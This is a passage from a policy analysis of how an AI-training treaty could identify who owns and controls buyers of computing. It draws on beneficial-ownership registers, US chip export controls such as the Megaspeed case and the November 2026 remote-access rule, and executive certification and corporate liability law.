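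They suggested that one reason might be that nobody checked the entries in public registers of beneficial owners, the main reform of those years. Britain's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025 Britain began requiring directors and the people who control companies to verify their identities. That should remove absurd entries, but a nominee with a genuine passport passes the check.

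The international rule is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that sets standards against money laundering. It asks countries to ensure that their authorities can quickly obtain accurate information about who owns and controls companies. The FATF tightened it in March 2022, requiring a register of beneficial owners or an equally efficient alternative. That year, the FATF also reviewed its country assessments and found that 52 percent of the assessed countries had the necessary laws and only 9 percent were getting effective results.

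In 2019 David Lewis, executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, spoke of "a 100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks, such as checking customers, and said the work too often became box-ticking.

### The registers at the end of 2026

The US Corporate Transparency Act created a national register by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that tracks illicit money. The rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, which left about 20,000 foreign companies covered.

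The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information it held on Americans. Foreign companies registered to do business in a state must still report, but only their foreign owners. If A's founder is American and sets up a shell company in Delaware, nobody has to report anything. If the founder uses a Cayman company registered in Texas, the company must file but will not name the founder.

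The original rule would not have covered A or B either, because it exempted large operating companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries. It targeted small companies with no visible business, so it would have covered the shell company that rents from F.

The Act is still law. A federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge in December 2025, and Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 5 October 2026. Later that month, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. One of their arguments, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026), is that a foreign company can now avoid reporting by creating an American subsidiary. The states have also asked the court to stop FinCEN from deleting the records, which National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's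 Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) says FinCEN plans to do by February 2027. If the states win after that date, FinCEN may have to collect the records again.

New York's own disclosure law for limited liability companies, a common type of American company, took effect in January 2026. But it borrows its definitions from the federal rules, and JD Supra's *The Corporate Transparency Act* notes that this has left it uncertain which companies the law covers. Banks must still ask companies that open accounts who their beneficial owners are.

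The European Union kept its registers of beneficial owners but closed them to the general public after the Court of Justice struck down the rule that let anyone search them, in November 2022. A 2024 directive gives access to the authorities, to banks and others that must check their customers, and to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists investigating money laundering. Under the Irish rules, described in Mondaq's *Ireland Implements New Rules Regarding Third-Party Access To Beneficial Ownership Registers*, a journalist applies to the registrar, who must decide within 12 working days and can grant a certificate that lasts three years.

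Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the new access rules in place. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reported that in September the European Commission sent formal warnings to 18 of the 27, including France, Germany and Luxembourg, for missing the deadlines or failing to notify it of their measures.

An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 will set one definition of a beneficial owner for all member states. It keeps the ownership threshold at 25 percent, lets the Commission lower it for riskier kinds of company, and requires nominees to disclose whom they act for. Unlike the American sanctions rule, it multiplies indirect stakes down the chain, so a person who owns half of a company that owns 40 percent of another has 20 percent of the second. Control counts separately from ownership. Some countries also ask for proof of ownership or control. In Belgium, a company must upload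 documents such as an extract from its share register or a shareholders' agreement, according to ALTIUS's *Can Anyone Access The UBO Register?* (2026).

### Three rules for large buyers of computing

A treaty therefore could not rely on general company registers. It would need its own rule for companies that buy or rent large amounts of computing. Drafters have three main options.

They could set up a register of the owners of every company that holds large computing capacity, attached to the declarations of chips and data centres. It would be much smaller than a register of 32 million companies, so officials could read each filing, ask for the documents that Belgium requires and visit the offices. It would still depend on what companies chose to file. In its analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that people who use companies to escape liability would willingly disclose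 their identities, and a developer hiding a training run has even more reason to lie.

They could instead make the signer disclose the beneficial owners as part of the certification, so that a knowing lie would be a crime. RAISE already requires large developers to file a list of owners, though no officer has to certify it. Certified disclosure would work well for A, whose chief executive knows the founder, and would reveal the connection with E. It would help much less with the shell company, where the signer is the nominee. An honest signer might also know only that an investment fund owns 30 percent of the company, not who is behind the fund.

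The third option is to make large customers prove which human beings control them and where the money came from. Without that proof, the law would presume that the purchase was prohibited, and F could not supply more than a set amount, perhaps the million chip-hours suggested earlier for the customer's signature. Under the other two options officials have to uncover a hidden owner, but here the customer has to prove its ownership, so each extra layer of companies makes the customer's own task harder.

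The most useful question is where the company's money came from. A nominee can produce a passport, but would struggle to explain how a company with no business got $140 million to rent chips.

Ordinary buyers would need protection from a rule this strict. A listed company may have no shareholder near 25 percent, and a start-up may have a dozen investors. The law should let them qualify by showing who can start and stop a training run, and should require a regulator to decide disputed cases within a few weeks.

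The presumption would make cloud firms do the checking, and the experiment suggests how they might behave. Firms that form companies were less likely to ask for certified documents when a customer offered extra money, and a $140 million contract would be a far bigger temptation. Mentioning the FATF's rules made little difference. But when emails to American firms mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, offers to form a company anonymously fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of approaches. Cloud firms should therefore need licences that they can lose, and answer to a domestic agency they already fear rather than a distant treaty body.

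The presumption should come first, because it applies before training starts. A register would then let officials compare filings from different cloud firms and notice when one person is behind several customers. The signer's duty would add a criminal penalty for anyone who lied at either stage.

### Disclosure down the chain of resellers

Cloud firms do not always know their final customers. F might sell computing time to a reseller, which sells it to a second reseller, which rents it to the shell company. A check on F's direct customer would find a respectable business and miss the shell company.

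For the related problem of access to frontier AI models, the Atlantic Council has proposed extending vendor checks and the disclosure of beneficial owners to the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers. It also wants export officials to track the officers and controlling owners of restricted companies, so that they cannot start afresh under a new company name. For a treaty, that could mean checking whether anyone who ran a company caught training AI illegally now runs or controls a new buyer of chips.

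Applied to computing, the proposal would require each reseller to collect its customer's ownership details and pass them up to F, which could refuse to supply the chips if any details were missing. A dishonest reseller could still pass on a false name, and a reseller in a country outside the treaty might pass on nothing, so F should have the right to question the final customer directly.

A customer could also split its order into many small ones. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models, according to the Atlantic Council. Splitting is harder when the customer is training a model, because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly. F can see that traffic no matter which accounts pay, so the threshold should apply to each group of linked chips as well as to each customer.

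### Privacy objections

Opponents of ownership disclosure argue that it treats millions of honest people as suspects. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that opening ownership registers to everyone seriously interfered with the rights to private life and the protection of personal data, since anyone could learn about a person's investments. The Court remained cautious in September 2026, when it ruled that EU company law does not require the disclosure of information about all shareholders, including those with small stakes (Stinga and Zachariou, 2026, *European court decides on public access to shareholder information*).

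American business groups objected to both the paperwork and the intrusion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Wipes Beneficial Ownership Database in Permanent Removal of Anti-Corruption Safeguards* reports that a House committee voted 26 to 25 in April for the "Repealing Big Brother Overreach Act", a bill to repeal the Corporate Transparency Act.

Supporters reply that a register need not be public. FinCEN's was open mainly to law enforcement and to banks checking their customers. Congress made leaking its contents punishable by up to five years in prison, compared with two years for filing false information. The appeals court that upheld the Act also rejected the claim that it was, on its face, an unreasonable search. The complaint about small businesses hardly applies to a rule for companies that rent thousands of AI chips.

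Transparency International EU argues for public access to company ownership registers because outsiders find things that officials miss. In 2018, its Czech branch used Slovakia's open register to show that the Czech prime minister was the beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Transparency International EU also points out that in 2020, the year after Luxembourg opened its register, more companies closed there than opened, for the first time. This is weaker evidence, since the pandemic also began that year.

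Public access matters less for a treaty on AI training, where the main readers would be inspectors with legal powers. It is harder to decide whether other member states should see the owners' names. A government might use them to put pressure on a rival developer's investors, or to find the assets of its critics abroad. Each state could keep its own companies' owners confidential and let other states ask only whether the same person was behind two companies. Yes-or-no answers would be enough to connect twenty shell companies if they all list their real owner, but every answer would be no if the owner used a different nominee for each.

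## What AI chip export controls show about offshore subsidiaries and rented computing

The closest evidence that developers move AI training to companies and countries that a rule doesn't cover comes from American controls on AI chips. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), since October 2022 American companies have typically needed a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, to sell advanced chips to China. BIS extended the controls in 2023 to chips bound for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and in 2026 to chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent.

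### The headquarters test

The 2022 controls depended mostly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese developer could have them delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS (2023) closed that route with a headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a company, in any country, whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

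BIS wanted to stop companies from continuing to train their AI models by "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries." A does this in the earlier example when it trains through B. The test deals well with B because it starts from the customer and works up to the ultimate parent, which stays the same even if a developer puts five companies between itself and the customer.

BIS had already written a rule that followed companies abroad, but ten months later it chose not to apply one to American developers. Its 2024 reporting proposal placed no duties on their foreign subsidiaries, so BIS would have treated an American developer's Irish subsidiary as Irish, even though it would have treated a Chinese developer's as Chinese.

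The headquarters test applied to chips that a Chinese company's subsidiary bought, but not to computing capacity it rented. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the cloud firm sent the user no goods, software or technology. A seller needed a licence to supply 10,000 chips to a Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary, but often did not need one to supply the same chips to an unrelated Malaysian company that rented them to the developer.

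BIS did discourage some of this renting. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement on supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies. BIS called this a "red flag", a sign that the seller should investigate, because the model might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

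### Why enforcement became uncertain in 2025

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the rule also moved the headquarters test for those chips from its own section of the regulations into the section containing the new worldwide requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

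Lawyers noted at the time that BIS had announced no change to the older controls. But BIS had partly stopped enforcing the section that now contained the older test, and it had not formally withdrawn the rule that put the test there. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes industry-wide confusion that could have led companies to break the law by accident.

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, January 2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to customers in China, but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A Chinese developer therefore had a better chance of getting H200s approved for delivery to Beijing than to its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

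In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to sell to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, as they had since November 2023. Genuine data centre operators that were following the other rules could keep using the chips they had until BIS told them otherwise.

It is unclear how much training capacity moved in the meantime. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed person in the chip supply chain put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter stating the requirement. If so, Nvidia had no reason to be unsure about the requirement, although companies that resold its products might have.

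The episode shows a weakness of criminal penalties. If executives had been required to certify compliance with the export rules that year, a seller's chief executive who had read the May 2025 announcement too broadly could have signed in good faith and escaped punishment under a rule like section 906. BIS made this defence possible by moving a paragraph.

### Reports of Chinese developers training abroad

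The Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that two Chinese technology companies, Alibaba and TikTok's creator ByteDance, were training their latest language models in data centres in South-east Asia. Chinese companies usually leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited reports about the same two companies in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 15 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, she complained that his department had left the route open despite warnings. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, made the same point to Congress in 2025 when he introduced a bill to cover remote access. Politicians from both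 parties treated the renting as a gap in the law, which is some evidence that it was not an obvious breach.

Evidence from the chip market also comes from unnamed people, but it does not depend on anonymous accounts of particular training runs. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that, after BIS restricted renting in November 2026, sellers appeared to be looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. Before the restriction, Nvidia had said that it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A seller has little reason to set such a limit unless some customers are near it.

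This evidence shows that developers chose among legal routes according to what each one allowed. When BIS closed the route through subsidiaries, renting computing power became more attractive, and developers did not need secret companies to do it. The evidence does not show how large the training runs were or whether any exceeded 10^26 operations.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore data centre company, is the best-documented case. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, it began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director from March to November that year. In November, Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, became Megaspeed's sole owner. The headquarters test took effect the same month, but nobody has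 shown a connection.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia and that its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. At the H100 price used earlier, that sum would buy about 147,000 chips, enough for four simultaneous 90-day training runs at the treaty limit. Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region.

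The official investigation began well before the public heard about it:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible breaches of export controls |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin their own investigation, into possible false declarations about purchases of servers |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
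| June 2025 | American agents inspect Megaspeed in Singapore and interview Alice Huang; Nvidia stops selling to the company |
| Later in 2025 | The US Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed told NPR that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and had hired outside lawyers to count its chips and check its compliance with export controls.

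Singapore's authorities did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations, partly because they had received limited information from the United States and other countries. The police gave her a stern warning after concluding that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role. In late November they were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom had been in Singapore since the investigation began.

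Megaspeed's case also shows that a company register can reveal little about who is in charge. Public records list one director for both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong. Investigators had treated Alice Huang as chief executive, chair and a key controller, although she had stopped being a registered director in 2023. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm. If a law had required "the director" to certify compliance, only Tan would have had to sign.

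The seven companies on the Entity List are Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries, a Thai subsidiary and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian subsidiaries. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never redirected restricted chips.

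Commerce listed each company by name. Its stated reason, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), was the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users. Commerce can list a company without a conviction. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, when Megaspeed already had its chips.

### The rule on remote access

BIS released a rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026, a week before the listings. News reports about ties between Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang had already caused a political scandal. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026) gives the rule's publication date as 19 November, the day it took effect.

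Under the rule, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies. These are the companies that the headquarters test already covered. The set amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 carries out about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes its TPP about 16,000:

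12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. This threshold is far below the roughly 100,000 H100s in the 2024 reporting proposal. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

BIS also wrote the rule to catch several ways of splitting or disguising the renting:

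- **Several sites.** The threshold applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that these are separate sites connected so that they work as a single pool. They do not need a common owner.
- **Intermediaries.** Access counts if it goes "to or for" a covered company. This includes renting to a customer from another country who trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in training one, or supplies one.
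- **Later changes.** If a data centre bought chips for permitted work and later rents them to a covered company above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change. This applies even if someone else imported the chips.
- **Missing records.** Sellers must obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether covered persons directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use.

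National Law Review (2026) adds that data centres already providing this much computing to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Sellers also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files monthly reports. Holland & Knight notes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

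The presumption about missing records is close to the earlier proposal that large customers should have to prove who controls them. BIS placed the burden on the seller, who passes it to the data centre, which has to ask the customer. According to CNBC, chip sellers responded within about ten days by telling specialist cloud firms to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted more chips, although BIS had restricted only renting above the threshold.

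That response shows that a supplier of scarce goods can change its customers' behaviour faster than a prosecutor can, and that a strict presumption can hurt lawful buyers. Under a treaty, cloud firms might refuse all customers from countries that have not joined, including universities that rent a few dozen chips.

### Objections and remaining gaps

Nvidia reportedly objected to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. The company warned customers that the bill would give the government broader power over access to cloud services and could expose cloud firms and their customers to legal action. That argument also has some force against a law implementing an AI treaty, so such a law should protect firms that have checked their customers and kept the records.

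The bill also bears on whether BIS had the power to write its November rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to control renting. A company that challenged the rule in court could use this against BIS. WilmerHale's doubt is about BIS's authority under an export law, so it wouldn't apply to a treaty law that Congress passed directly.

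Another critic, Chris McGuire, who formerly worked on export controls at the National Security Council, argued in May 2026 that chip factories no longer had to check closely whether they were making advanced chips for Chinese shell companies. The November rule tightened the controls on factories, and some chip designers now need approval wherever the chips are going.

McGuire also doubted that listing Megaspeed would have much effect. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports his complaint that Commerce had omitted the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware replied that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made, so Megaspeed would lose access to those but might still be able to buy weaker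 ones. The reply seems right for frontier training.

The rule exempts data centres that provide computing only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products, posts or videos for users. The seller must report the arrangement to BIS. But the same chips can train a language model overnight, and a report filed beforehand would not reveal that training.

A developer could also rent from several data centres that each stay below 750 chips. It would need about 43 such data centres for a 90-day run at the treaty limit. If they worked together on one model, they would be linked and the threshold would apply to their total, though each seller would see only one site. If the developer ran separate experiments, the sites would not be linked and the rule would let them continue.

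If A's ultimate parent moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, and no Chinese company controlled the parent, A would no longer be a covered company. Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, though its product relied mainly on other companies' models. A headquarters can be easier to move than a training team, depending on how strictly regulators define "headquarters".

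Enforcement of export controls may matter more than their wording. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* carried a Reuters report that Washington had held off listing more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed for the same reason. Washington also suspended the Affiliates Rule under the same pressure, as part of a trade truce.

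### Companies B to F under the headquarters test

Suppose A is headquartered in China and B to F are all in Japan, where sellers need no licence to supply ordinary local customers. The other owners of C and D are Japanese.

| Company | Buying advanced chips | Renting more than 750 H100s in a foreign data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, wholly owned by A | Licence needed since November 2023 | Licence needed since November 2026 |
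| C, 50 percent, run by A | Unclear if only ownership counts; probably needed if control counts | Needed if C trains for A, whoever its parent is |
| D, 40 percent, A appoints the chief executive | Unclear; depends on control | Needed if D trains for A |
| E, no shares, same founder | Probably not needed | Needed only if E trains for A or supplies it with models |
| F, renting to a shell company | Not needed unless A is the real buyer or F's main user | Needed if A is behind the shell company |

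The term "ultimate parent" implies that every company has one, but C has two equal owners. If ownership is the test, neither has a majority. If A's power to run C makes A the parent, C is Chinese even though a Japanese company owns half of it. Holland & Knight reads a note in the November rule to mean that sellers must consider control as well as ownership. A careful seller would apply for a licence, but if a seller didn't, this ambiguity would make it harder for a prosecutor to prove that the seller knew C needed one.

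The words "to or for" make this dispute less important. If C trains a model that A will use, a data centre that knows this needs a licence to rent C the chips, whichever owner counts as the parent. The same wording covers D.

The test does not cover E if its headquarters really are in Japan, because its controller is a person rather than a parent company. The customer records that sellers must obtain also cover control by "persons located in" the embargoed countries, so a founder living in China would appear in them. The seller might therefore learn of the connection to A but not need a licence because of it.

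BIS said in November 2026 that the 2023 headquarters test had always applied if a Chinese company was the real buyer of the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Under that reading, a seller that knew A was behind the shell company would have needed a licence to supply F with 32,000 chips for the shell's run, even before the new rule.

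### What was lawful, alleged and proved

BIS's claim about the earlier rule makes it hard to say which of the past arrangements were legal. WilmerHale describes the treatment of indirect access as "less settled" before November 2026. The separate kinds of conduct look like this:

| Conduct | Legal position when it happened | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign data centre rented less than half of its computing to Chinese developers | Generally outside the rules, on BIS's own advice, until 19 November 2026 | Press reports from unnamed sources |
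| A foreign data centre bought chips mainly to serve Chinese developers | Needed a licence, according to BIS in November 2026; less clear to companies before then | Press reports; no court ruling |
| Sellers supplied Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad without a licence between May 2025 and May 2026 | Needed a licence, according to BIS | One unnamed source's estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips |
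| Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China | Illegal without a licence | Official suspicion, which the company denies; no court ruling |

The cases American prosecutors have proved mainly concern smuggled chips. In October 2025, for example, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Smuggling is more like secret training than training through an open subsidiary, because the smugglers hid where the chips were going, while Chinese developers that rented computing in Malaysia had much less to hide.

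### What would carry over to a treaty

The history of the chip controls suggests that certifications should cover rented computing from the first day. BIS took 13 months to extend its controls from China to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and another three years to cover rented computing. A developer could have finished a dozen 90-day training runs in those three years. A certification that named every subsidiary but covered only the chips they owned would repeat the mistake of leaving out rented chips.

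The phrase "to or for" would also work in a certification. A's chief executive could certify that no company had carried out an unapproved run for A or any company in its group, using owned or rented chips. BIS's reading of "for" includes a customer who only supplies a finished model to a Chinese company. That is too broad for a criminal offence, since A might buy access to a lawful model without knowing how its developer had trained it. The treaty wording should cover only training that someone in the group requested, paid for or directed.

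The headquarters test would be less useful for deciding which companies belong to the group, because it is meant to keep technology from companies of certain countries, while a treaty limit would apply to every developer. A treaty could use the test to decide which government receives the group's certification, since the country where the ultimate parent has its headquarters is an obvious choice. A parent that moved to a country outside the treaty should still have to certify in any country where it trained models or bought chips.

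Under its January 2026 policy, BIS considers applications to sell H200s to China case by case only if the exporter certifies several facts, including that American orders will not be delayed. The exporter must also show that the customer screens out unauthorised remote users, and list remote users whose ultimate parents are in China, Russia and six other places. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely. Under a treaty law, investigators could compare such a list with the developers' own. If Nvidia's list showed a company from A's group using 10,000 chips and A's certification left it out, investigators could start with that company.

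The governments of countries where the chips are located could provide another record. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. A treaty could have all its members report the same information about data centres on their territory, whoever owned them.

Other features of the chip controls would be hard to copy. The controls work because a few companies, most of them American or dependent on American technology, supply nearly all the advanced chips, so the United States can impose conditions on a data centre in Malaysia. Other members of a treaty would lack that power, and members would have to agree on how the United States would use it for them. That power would weaken if China learned to make enough chips of its own.

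Alibaba and ByteDance had reason to go abroad because they could not easily get the best chips in China. American developers can get those chips at home, so they have had much less reason to leave. A treaty limit would give them a new reason, but the chip controls cannot show how many would act on it.

The controls also provide no evidence on whether having to sign a certification deters anyone, because the licence duties fall on sellers and data centres. No executive at Alibaba or ByteDance had to state where the company trained its models. Under a group certification, Alibaba's chief executive would have had to list Apex and the chips it used. Investigators could then have compared that list with Speedmatrix's records and questioned the chief executive about any conflict.

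## Holding signers and parents answerable across borders

A chief executive questioned about such a conflict would probably say that nobody had mentioned the training run. Whether that defense works depends on what the law expects a signer to know about other companies. Supporters of the narrow view think signers should be responsible only for what they can see, while supporters of group certification think a signer who controls a company should have to find out what it is doing.

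### What counts as knowing

Where a law like section 906 requires knowledge, courts also accept proof of wilful blindness. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In that case, a Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law. An executive who ordered a review of the group's training and hid D from the reviewers would closely fit the definition.

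An executive who simply never asked about D would not fit it. Some regulators therefore define knowledge more broadly, as in the Affiliates Rule and the Iran rules. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a US Treasury proposal that also includes "reason to know". A duty of reasonable inquiry goes further, because the signer has to look for the facts. American lawyers already have this duty under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, where signing a court paper certifies that the lawyer made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Judges punish breaches with costs and similar sanctions, not prison.

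Suppose A's chief executive sees that D spent $140 million in three months on what its accounts call "customer support computing", but the money went to an unapproved training run.

| Standard | What the government would have to prove about A's chief executive |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge | They knew that D was training above the limit |
| Wilful blindness | They believed it probably was, and told staff to stop sending them D's reports |
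| Reason to know | A reasonable executive who had seen that bill would have suspected a run |
| Reasonable inquiry | They signed without asking D what the money had bought |

Prison is a fair penalty for an executive who knew or who deliberately avoided knowing. For one who only failed to ask, a fine or the loss of a year's bonus is more proportionate, and the government could impose either on a lower standard of proof.

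### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

In the HealthSouth prosecution described earlier, most of the evidence of what Scrushy knew came from people who had worked for him. The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005) records that he faced 85 counts in November 2003 and 58 after a new indictment in September 2004. The jury voted on 36. All five of his former finance chiefs testified against him, and one of them, Bill Owens, had secretly recorded their conversations. Scrushy did not testify. CBS News reported that his lawyers called Owens the leader of the fraud. The magazine CFO reported that the verdict came on the 21st day of deliberations.

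Witnesses who have pleaded guilty usually hope for lighter sentences, which gives jurors a reason to doubt them. A judge in the related civil case found in May 2003 that the finance chiefs' testimony lacked credibility, and called the recording "ambivalent at best", according to a Washington Post article reposted by the University of Wollongong. Jurors expressed similar doubts after the verdict.

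Scrushy's acquittal reveals less about certification than people often assume. The Sarbanes-Oxley charge was "one out of 36 counts", according to the law professor John Coffee, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2005). The jury rejected the other 35 as well, so it would probably not have convicted him under a differently worded certification. The CBS report also gives some support to certification, since junior staff balked at continuing the fraud in mid-2002, when the new Act's penalties were putting the scheme under pressure.

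Scrushy settled the SEC's civil case for $81 million two years before he lost the shareholders' suit, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009).

In an AI case, prosecutors could rely less on accomplices, because chip bills and job logs would show what D had done, though not what A's chief executive had understood. Lawmakers elsewhere have addressed the difficulty of proving what executives knew by giving the company a duty that applies regardless of their knowledge.

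### Failing to prevent a crime

The United Kingdom has gone furthest. According to JD Supra, the Bribery Act 2010 was the first British law to make a company guilty of failing to prevent a crime, and Parliament used the same model for tax evasion in 2017. Under section 7 of the Act, a company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win business for it. Its only defence is that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

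The first settlement under section 7 concerned a foreign affiliate. Two executives of Stanbic Bank Tanzania arranged a $6 million payment to a local firm to win a government bond deal for Stanbic and its London sister company, Standard Bank. In 2015 Standard Bank agreed to pay about $32 million, including compensation to Tanzania, because its anti-bribery checks had been inadequate. Prosecutors did not claim that it had knowingly taken part.

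Parliament extended the model to fraud in a 2023 Act, and Benson, Good and colleagues (2024), in *UK Government Publishes Guidance on the New 'Failure to Prevent Fraud' Offence*, give its starting date as 1 September 2025. The Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the official guidance, explains who is responsible for whom:

- The offence applies to large organisations, which meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Subsidiaries anywhere in the world count towards these figures.
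- Employees, agents and subsidiaries are automatically "associated" with the organisation. Anyone else is associated while providing services on its behalf, with or without a contract.
- A parent can be guilty if its subsidiary commits a fraud intended to benefit the parent or the parent's clients. It isn't responsible for a subsidiary's unrelated frauds.
- Prosecutors need not show that any director or senior manager knew. The organisation has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures or that it was reasonable to have none.

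A similar offence for AI would make A guilty if B carried out an unauthorised training run for A's benefit. A would usually not be guilty if C had trained a model only for C's other owner. Renting chips from F would not by itself make F associated with A, because the Home Office distinguishes services provided to an organisation from services provided on its behalf.

The fraud offence does not make managers individually liable for failing to prevent the crime, so it would complement a certification rather than replace it. Courts might also accept a well-written compliance manual as a reasonable procedure. An AI law could reduce this risk by listing minimum procedures, such as comparing each affiliate's chip bills with its declared training.

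The two British offences differ in how far they reach abroad. The bribery offence applies to any company that does part of its business in the United Kingdom, wherever the bribe takes place. The fraud offence requires a link to the country, such as a victim there, and the Home Office leaves a foreign subsidiary's fraud to the local authorities when there is no such link. A training offence should follow the bribery model, and the test should be whether the run would have been unlawful at home, because it may be legal where it happened.

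### One undertaking in EU competition law

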